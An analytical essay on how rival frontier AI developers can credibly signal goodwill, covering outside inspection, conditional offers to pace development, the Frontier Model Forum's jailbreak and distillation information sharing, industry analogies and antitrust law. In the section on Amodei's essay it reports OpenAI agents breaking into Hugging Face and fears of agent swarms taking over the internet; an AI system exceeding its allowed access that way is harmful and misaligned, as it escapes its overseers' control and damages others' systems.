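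Anthropic's arrangement has already produced one report that was uncomfortable for the company. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that the assessment's finding of a significant speed-up had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

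Inspection is limited as a signal between competitors because the evidence that would best show a rival what a company is doing may also help the rival catch up. The rival therefore gets the inspector's conclusion without the evidence behind it, and has to trust the inspector. METR is well placed for this role because it is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could in principle assure each that the other is keeping to some standard without passing on any secrets, though the published terms don't commit it to do so. The inspector's conclusion may also alarm a competitor as much as reassure it, because a company whose research is accelerating is pulling ahead even if it is careful.

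Inspection may also benefit a developer in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but that it also gains from being known for responsible practices. He said that many recruits choose Anthropic for this reason, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, as he asks them to, those companies become much more interested in the practices. If Amodei is right, the hiring advantage offsets part of the burden of inspection, and even a hostile developer has a commercial reason to accept it. Wider inspection would improve safety, but agreeing to it would then reveal less about a developer's intentions. OpenAI's program followed Anthropic's within weeks, and both companies had also signed the White House accord, which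 calls for external auditors.

### Support for Anthropic against the defense department

In early 2026, Anthropic's competitors had a chance to sacrifice something on its behalf. The US defense department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

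Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two restrictions, that the agreement reflected them, and that he had asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. He also opposed the supply-chain label. He later conceded that the deal was rushed and looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI gave up little when Altman voiced support, and it gained a contract as its rival lost one. A hostile competitor would happily have voiced the same support and taken the contract. It would also have had reason to oppose the label, because the government could apply it to any developer that refused its terms. Still, a friendly company might have signed too, hoping to calm the dispute or preserve the restrictions. Suppose a hostile company would take such a contract 95 percent of the time and a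 friendly one 70 percent of the time. An observer who had put the chance that OpenAI was friendly at 30 percent should then lower it to 24 percent. If OpenAI had turned the contract down, the estimate should have risen to 72 percent.

Employees took more risk than their companies did. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to back Anthropic's two restrictions, though some signed anonymously. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, acting in a personal capacity, submitted a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Those who gave their names could have damaged their careers and had little to gain from Anthropic's success. Their support is fairly good evidence that many researchers at rival firms cared more about these limits than about their employers' advantage. It is much weaker evidence about the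 firms, because the signers did not decide which contracts to accept.

Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic in some products and sells a great deal to the defense department, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This risked annoying an important customer, a risk OpenAI's leadership had avoided. But Microsoft had a business reason to file, because it offers Claude to its own customers and stood to lose if the label stayed in place.

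## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals, so leaders of several frontier developers have said that they would slow down if their rivals did too. This condition protects the developer making the offer, which gives up nothing until the others act, but it also makes the offer easy for a hostile developer to make.

### Why the offer proves little

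The economist Robert Aumann described the difficulty in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) with a game for two players who choose at the same time. Applied to two AI developers, the payoffs look like this, with the first developer's payoff given first:

| | Second slows down | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows down | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer that is sure its rival will slow down should slow down too, because it gets 9 rather than 8. If it expects the rival to race, it should race and get 7 rather than 0. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is better only when 9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), which means p must be above 87.5 percent.

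Suppose the rival announces that it will slow down. It wants to be believed whether or not it is sincere, because even if it plans to race, it gets 8 when the other developer slows down and only 7 when both race. Aumann concluded that the announcement carries no information about what the rival will do.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguished two tests for a statement of intent. A statement is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If someone wants to eat with a friend and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests, since she has a reason to go where he expects her and gains nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

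| Situation | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Friends choosing a restaurant | Yes | Yes |
| Aumann's game | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives neither player a reason to do so, even if the other player believes it. In the earlier race example, the developer with enmity of 0.6 ranks the four outcomes in the same order as Aumann's players, while the developer with enmity of 0.8 is in a prisoner's dilemma. Both gain when a rival is cautious, whatever they do themselves, so both will offer to slow down. The rival therefore can't tell from the offer which kind of developer made it.

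Farrell and Rabin gave a commercial example very close to the AI case, in which one of two competing firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The speaker would profit for a while from the other's restraint even if it never cut its own output. The offer could become self-signaling if cheating were punished severely enough to leave the cheat worse off than if it had never proposed the deal. Farrell and Rabin also noted that competition law discourages such talk between firms about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion behind the law that the talk can work.

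*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's argument that talk would not help in his game. In Barcelona, 162 people played three versions of the game with anonymous partners. Without messages, players cooperated 35 percent of the time. When one player could first send a message about what they intended to do, the other cooperated 94 percent of the time after a cooperative message. In the version with Aumann's exact payoff proportions, senders announced cooperation in 89 of 90 rounds and kept their word in 79 of those 89 (88.8 percent), which was barely often enough to make believing them worthwhile.

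The messages worked much less well when everyone knew the sender had chosen an action before writing. Players then cooperated only 52 percent of the time after a cooperative message, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80 percent of the time, but 90 percent of all choices were defections. Charness also reported an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. The players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time and cooperated 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages.

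So an offer to slow down may help if both developers would prefer a joint slowdown and neither has settled its plans. A company that has already bought the chips and scheduled its next training run is more like the senders who chose their move before sending a message. The students in Barcelona were also playing for about $10 each, whereas a developer that wrongly trusts a rival's offer could lose its place in the industry.

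### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own systems. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might eventually design its own successors and that people could lose control of them. They thought the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. If there were systems for verifying a slowdown, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

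Anthropic's offer depended on systems that did not exist and on agreement among several companies in more than one country. It was also worded as a forecast ("We expect") rather than a promise. A developer that thought the conditions would never be met could have made the same offer without expecting to slow down. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objected to headlines that presented Anthropic's statement as a call for a pause, and called the statement's language "deliberately vague".

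The statement was more specific about the obstacles, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. A credible pause would therefore need rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces as a precedent, but added that such arrangements took decades to build. This candor is mildly reassuring, although a company looking for reasons not to slow down could have listed the same obstacles. Anthropic also promised to research verification and bring other developers together to discuss it. Rivals can check whether it does so, but this work requires little sacrifice and would not slow its model development.

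OpenAI instead argued, in a report published the day before, that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI offered rivals even less, since it did not say it would slow down if they did. But a law, unlike a conversation between companies, could bind a hostile developer.

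Anthropic said it could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that this ignored many possible effects of a lone pause. It noted that Claude Mythos Preview had been a wake-up call for governments. A lone pause would have been better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a conditional offer, because it would have set Anthropic back whether or not anyone followed.

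### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

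An early version of the page listed 1,171 signers, and Jack Clark later put the number at about 1,337. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced an early count of 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff, based on LinkedIn numbers), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9 percent). SpaceX's AI business was conspicuously absent.

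Altman did not sign the letter. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He called the letter "very important" but said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #179 Part 2*. His missing signature is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI was less willing than Anthropic to slow down. Amodei signed, but his signature did not commit Anthropic to anything.

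A hostile company would have had little reason to fear the letter, because it asked a government to prepare for a decision that might never come, and any resulting rules would also bind competitors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, objected that phrases such as "may need" played down the danger. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because fewer people would have signed a stronger letter.

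The letter may still have reduced developers' doubts about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In Aumann's game, a friendly developer races only because it doubts that its rival will slow down. Its leaders have somewhat less reason for doubt if they learn that the rival's senior researchers also want a way to slow down, and know that the rival has learned the same about their own staff. But the signers were self-selected and most employees didn't sign, so the list doesn't show what a typical researcher wants, let alone what a board would approve.

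### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that developers should slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

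| Step | Who would have to act | Did Amodei commit Anthropic to do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Each frontier company | Yes, immediately |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Frontier companies in democracies, with government support | No |
| Seek agreement with authoritarian governments | Democratic governments | No |

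Anthropic committed itself only to inspection. Amodei did not promise that it would train its next model later or more slowly than planned, and he stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Inspection is still a sensible first step, because evaluators inside a company could later confirm whether it had slowed down. Amodei called inspection the key step for verifying any commitment about pace.

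Three rival leaders replied on the same day, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounted:

| Time (Eastern) | Who replied | What he wrote | Commitment in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | None |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | None |

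Hassabis added that the details needed working through. None of the three gave a date, a limit or a condition under which his company would slow down. In an interview released that day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a share sale could be a real sacrifice, but a company can have many reasons to do it, and he gave the interview the day before the essay appeared. His later promise to admit outside evaluators came closer to answering the essay, because it matched the one thing Amodei had committed Anthropic to do.

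David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season maneuver. He was in effect asking for a costly signal, but his conclusion doesn't follow. In Aumann's game, even a developer that sincerely prefers a joint slowdown will keep racing if it is less than 87.5 percent sure that its rival will slow down. A hostile developer would keep racing too, so continuing to race reveals as little about a developer's motives as the offer did.

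Amodei also limited how much American companies should slow down, even if they did so together. If they slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, he wrote, those projects would pull ahead. This limit makes an offer more believable in one respect, because it doesn't require a slowdown so large that a company might refuse. But estimates of the lead vary, and a developer that wanted to stop cooperating could cite a low one. In November, Amodei turned to legislation, which would not depend on rivals' goodwill.

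### Triggers and verification

An offer has more force if the parties agree in advance on the event that will make them slow down. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with such a trigger:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
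3. Other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers analyze the danger and add safeguards.
5. They resume only when the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, the developer that discovers the danger stops first, so the companies don't all wait for each other. Alaga and Schuett described four versions. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, have one auditor test all their models, or pause because the law requires it. A shared auditor could also notify the other developers, which might ease some competition-law problems.

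Alaga and Schuett left open the scheme's hardest definitions, namely how dangerous a model must be to fail and how alike two models must be to count as similar. A hostile developer would have every reason to dispute both, and could also avoid the trigger by not running the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggested protecting whistleblowers and giving a third party the right to see documents and interview staff.

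In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. If Anthropic and Google had joined and this had counted as a failed test, they would have had to stop work on similar models even if they trusted their own safeguards. A developer about to overtake its rivals would find this very hard to accept. If it had agreed beforehand and then stopped when an auditor told it to, its rivals would learn much more than they did from the friendly replies to Amodei.

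Even the hostile developer in the race example would prefer that both companies keep to safe practice rather than both cut corners. It breaks its word only because it gains slightly more by cutting corners while the other company does not. If verification let inspectors catch cheating quickly enough to remove that gain, this developer would join a slowdown and stick to it, and its rivals would not need it to be friendly.

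### Small steps that rivals match

Developers can offer to slow down before a complete verification system exists. During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy he called graduated reciprocation. One side would announce a small conciliatory act that the other could easily check, carry it out whatever the reply, and invite the other side to respond with a step of its own. It would take larger steps only if the other side reciprocated. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not either. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had been negotiating one for years.

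Dividing a slowdown into small steps reduces the trust it requires. Suppose two developers play Aumann's game in ten rounds with a tenth of the stakes in each. One of them slows down in the first round and continues only if its rival did too. If the rival races, the developer loses 0.7 compared with racing, and then races for the other nine rounds. If the rival will keep slowing down for as long as the developer does, the developer ends up with the full 9. Racing throughout would get it 7.1 against this rival, if the rival stops cooperating after the first round. The attempt is therefore worthwhile when

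9p + 6.3(1 − p) > 7.1p + 7(1 − p)

which is true if p is above about 27 percent, rather than the 87.5 percent that the single large step required. Even a rival that cooperates for nine rounds and cheats in the tenth leaves the developer with 8.1, which is better than the 7 it would get if both raced throughout.

A hostile rival can also copy small steps easily, so the first few exchanges reveal little about its intentions, though later ones reveal more as the stakes rise. Anthropic's opening to evaluators in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's narrower one after it, looked like a first such exchange. A suitable second step might be for one company to delay a large training run by a month, let METR confirm the delay, and ask its rival to match it.

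### What a leader gains from slowing the field

Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted others to slow down because it was ahead. Futurism called the timing of its June statement convenient, since Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale days before the statement. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) said that every proposal in the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but clearly came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

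The companies' request for an exemption from competition law drew similar suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Developers need some legal protection to agree on a slowdown, but a cartel would also want competitors to agree to hold back a product, and Farrell and Rabin's two firms could have asked for the same exemption.

Whether a slowdown favors the leader depends on its form. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the rest. If they all halve their speed, the others need a year to reach the leader's present position, so the lead doubles. If they all stop at the leader's present level instead, the others catch up in six months and the lead disappears. Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress, which is closer to the first arrangement. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without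 sacrificing commercial advantage", so a hostile leader could willingly accept it.

The best reply to the critics is that only the leading developer has a lead to give up. A developer that is behind gains time to catch up whenever the leader stops, so its support for a pause is even weaker evidence of goodwill. Anthropic said in June that a lone pause would change which company was in front, and that loss is what would have made its pause informative. Its reluctance to accept the loss doesn't prove hostility, because a friendly leader might also refuse if it expected a careless rival to take its place.

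Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog a proposal that would test this reply. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. A leader that wanted above all to stay ahead would refuse, so acceptance would be strong evidence of low enmity. But the proposal has serious drawbacks. It would give everyone access to the most capable model, including people who might use it for hacking, and it would not stop others from using that model to build a better one. A friendly leader might therefore refuse too, so rivals would learn very little from a refusal.

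## Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers also cooperate through a permanent organization, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*. The members do not include SpaceX's AI business, Nvidia or any Chinese developer.

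The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks, and does not lobby.

Founding the Forum may be only weak evidence of trust between the four founders, three of which are frontier developers that compete directly. All four had just told the White House, in the voluntary commitments of the same month, that they would set up or join a body of this kind. They also had an interest in how governments would regulate them, and Fortune's (2023) coverage of the launch raised the concern that companies might end up helping to write lax rules for themselves. A company would want that influence whether it was friendly or hostile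 to its rivals.

### What members do, disclose and pay

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets these conditions for joining:

- A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.
- It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks.
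- It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, that these reviews may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations.
- It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

A developer that already has a safety framework meets most of these conditions. It has to show that a review could delay a model, but it does not have to show that a review has ever done so.

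The dues are small. The Forum's tax return, republished on the website Siviq, records $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024. The four founders were the only members for all but the last six weeks of that year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $3 million for the following year, by which time there were six members. The Forum does not publish a fee schedule, but an even split would come to $500,000 per company in both years, or $1.5 million over the three-year minimum. In the earlier examples, being believed friendly was worth $500 million to a developer of either type, so dues of 0.3 percent of that amount would not deter a hostile one.

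The founders also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program that they set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The test is useful and is available to regulators, academics and companies. But even if the four founders had paid for the whole fund, it would have cost them an average of $3 million each. Every developer also benefits from better tests for dangerous abilities, whatever it thinks of its competitors.

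The Forum has managed the fund directly since the nonprofit that used to run it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, which AI developers fund and govern, now decides who gets the remaining money to study the risks of those developers' products.

### Whether a member could be expelled

The published conditions cover how a company joins, but they set no penalty for a member whose safety practices get worse and no procedure for removing such a member. According to the tax return, only voting members can appoint new members, and each appoints one director. If the Forum's internal rules allow expulsion, the decision would therefore presumably fall to that member's competitors. They might hesitate because they would lose its dues and information, and because the expelled company could sue them for organizing a boycott.

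An expelled developer would lose access to what the other members share and face embarrassing publicity. But SpaceX's AI business competes at the frontier without belonging to the Forum, and it signed the White House accord alongside four of the Forum's members. Suppose expulsion would cost a developer $50 million and a serious lapse had a 2 percent chance of leading to expulsion. The expected penalty would be $1 million, compared with the $400 million in sales lost to a delayed release in the earlier example. Membership on these terms does very little to constrain a company.

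### The information-sharing agreement

Members can give each other something more valuable than dues. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary and narrow. It covers three kinds of information:

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in models | Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and attempts to corrupt its training data |
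| Threats against models | Who may be trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how |
| Dangerous capabilities | Signs that a model can help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own in harmful ways |

The process works roughly as follows:

1. A member discovers something in one of these categories and decides whether to share it. The agreement does not oblige it to.
2. It passes the information to other members through the Forum's secure channel. Companies outside the Forum do not receive it.
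3. The recipients may use it only for purposes connected with safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing the recipient's own systems.
4. The information stays confidential unless the members agree to turn some of it into public guidance.

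In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and to develop test data and guidance for handling questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum's *Privacy Notice* mentions safety classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous content, and says that the shared material may occasionally include users' prompts and a model's answers.

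The update does not give the number of reports or name the companies that made them. The Forum has since written that the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no examples. This secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but it means an outsider can't tell whether all six companies contribute equally or one contributes nearly everything.

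### Joining and handing over a flaw

A developer that signs the agreement gains access to its competitors' reports without having to share any of its own, so even a hostile developer would gladly sign. Reporting a serious flaw in one's own model takes more goodwill, because a rival could use the flaw to extract knowledge that the safeguards were protecting, or quietly steer customers away from the product. The agreement forbids both uses, but the developer that reported the flaw would have trouble proving that either had happened.

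Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that lets users turn its model into a hacking tool. Reporting it to the other members of the Forum costs the developer an expected $10 million, because the report might leak or a rival might misuse it. The developer gains $20 million from the other members' help in fixing the flaw and from a lower risk of a scandal that would hurt the whole industry. The other members gain $50 million by finding the same weakness in their own models. A friendly developer that is indifferent to its rivals' gains is $10 million better off if it reports the flaw, so it does. A hostile developer that counts half of its rivals' gains as its own loss would be $15 million worse off, so it keeps quiet.

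Members could learn a good deal about each other from reports like this. Suppose a friendly developer would share at least one serious flaw in a given year 60 percent of the time and a hostile one 15 percent of the time. A rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance that the developer was friendly should raise its estimate to 63 percent after such a report, above the 57 percent needed for cooperation in the earlier race example. After a year without a report, it should lower its estimate to 17 percent. In practice, silence is harder to interpret, because a company may have found nothing serious or its lawyers may have objected to sharing.

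The recipient also needs to know how serious a flaw is, since a hostile developer could share many trivial ones to look generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for public comment until December 21, 2026, may help. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement. Nobody from Meta did, though this is very weak evidence about Meta's view of the framework.

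The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as heavily dependent on trust, and warns that it quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its rules on confidentiality and permitted use reduce those fears, so companies need less trust in order to share. This is good for safety, but it also means that a report made under strong protections is weaker evidence of goodwill than the same report made without them.

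### Sharing against a common opponent

The Forum's best-known exchange of information concerns the copying of its members' models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a more capable one, which it can legitimately do with its own models. In "adversarial" distillation, it copies someone else's model without permission, for example by sending it huge numbers of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about such attempts by Chinese competitors.

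The companies have both safety and commercial reasons to cooperate against the copying of their models. A copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort as a defense of the American companies' commercial advantage, since rivals that copy their models can offer similar ones at much lower prices.

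FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese copying had begun to turn "foes into friends". The brief is right that the companies are cooperating on something that matters to them, but a hostile developer would have done the same. Suppose shared warnings save each of two developers $150 million a year in lost sales, and providing the warnings costs each $5 million. A friendly developer gains $145 million. A hostile developer, which again counts half of its rival's savings as a loss, still gains $70 million. Both types would share warnings, so the rival can't tell from the sharing which type it is dealing with.

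As with the shared disaster in the race model, developers can cooperate against a common threat without minding each other's success any less. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together and were bitter rivals within a few years of winning. If Chinese developers stopped copying American models, or if one American company found a technical defense it could keep to itself, the reason to cooperate would disappear.

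What the companies share could be more informative than the fact that they share. A list of suspicious accounts reveals little about the developer that provides it, but a full description of how a developer detects copying would also show its American competitors how to copy its models without being caught. Sharing that description would therefore show some trust in them. Published reports do not reveal whether any company has done so. The work may also build trust gradually, because security staff at rival firms get to know each other and learn who responds to requests for help.

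### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other dangerous industries have a longer record of this kind of cooperation. US chemical manufacturers adopted a program called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to commit to the program's principles and codes of practice, but in the program's first decade it did not require outside inspection and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

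King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 US chemical plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry, then examined which companies joined and whether members improved faster than non-members.

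The companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable ones, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. If this holds for AI, a rival should treat membership of a body without sanctions as no evidence of good conduct, or even as slight evidence against it. King and Lenox did not show that the program itself made companies worse, because members may have had other reasons for improving slowly. They also measured only emissions, although the codes were meant to prevent accidents too. Still, they compared members with non-members over ten years, which nobody has had the chance to do for the Frontier Model Forum.

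US nuclear operators chose a stricter design when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant, observing and interviewing its workers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are not public, but the chief executives of all the operators learn them at an annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums and requires the operators it covers to belong to INPO.

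INPO has also put pressure on individual companies. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the federal regulator shut down in 1987 after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
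|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | The members themselves | Teams that include peers from other operators | Nobody, beyond the evidence a company provides when it joins |
| Consequences of poor conduct | None in practice | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, higher premiums and pressure on the board | None stated |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak in the early years | Very strong |

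Safety in the nuclear industry improved greatly. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every US operator belongs, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

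The nuclear operators had advantages that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies, so a competitor could not take their customers after seeing their weaknesses. A regulator could also shut a plant if INPO's advice failed. AI developers do share the fear that gave Rees's book its title, because a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. That fear would give even a hostile developer a reason to accept peer inspection. If grades had real consequences, though, a developer that had been cutting corners would have more to lose by joining than a careful one, so membership would start to distinguish the two. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the body through which US securities firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for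 Frontier AI*).

### How competition law limits sharing

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually exchange technical warnings about security, but exchanging prices or costs, or agreeing to hold back products, is much riskier legally. The line is not always clear, and in June 2026 Meserole asked for better guidance on what companies may share, writing that it would be especially valuable for adversarial distillation.

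On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The sponsors presented it mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

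- Companies could exchange information or help each other with certain AI security risks. These include theft and copying by hostile states, help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce these risks. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.

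The second provision would cover many of the joint slowdowns that developers have discussed since the summer. To qualify, companies must act in good faith and for security, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving another purpose. If sued, they would have to prove that they had met these conditions. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the overall risk. The information-sharing provision does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market.

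The single-purpose requirement could be a problem for the kind of exchange the bill's sponsors had in mind. Developers that share warnings about Chinese copying protect the public from models without safeguards, but they also protect their own revenue. A company that sued them could argue that protecting revenue was a substantial purpose.

The bill has not become law. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*, and the bill tracker PolicyRisk showed no roll-call votes on it at the end of August. It will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. Google supports the bill and said in a statement, reposted by Capitol Releases, that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". Supporting the bill reveals no more about a developer's type than the companies' request for an exemption did.

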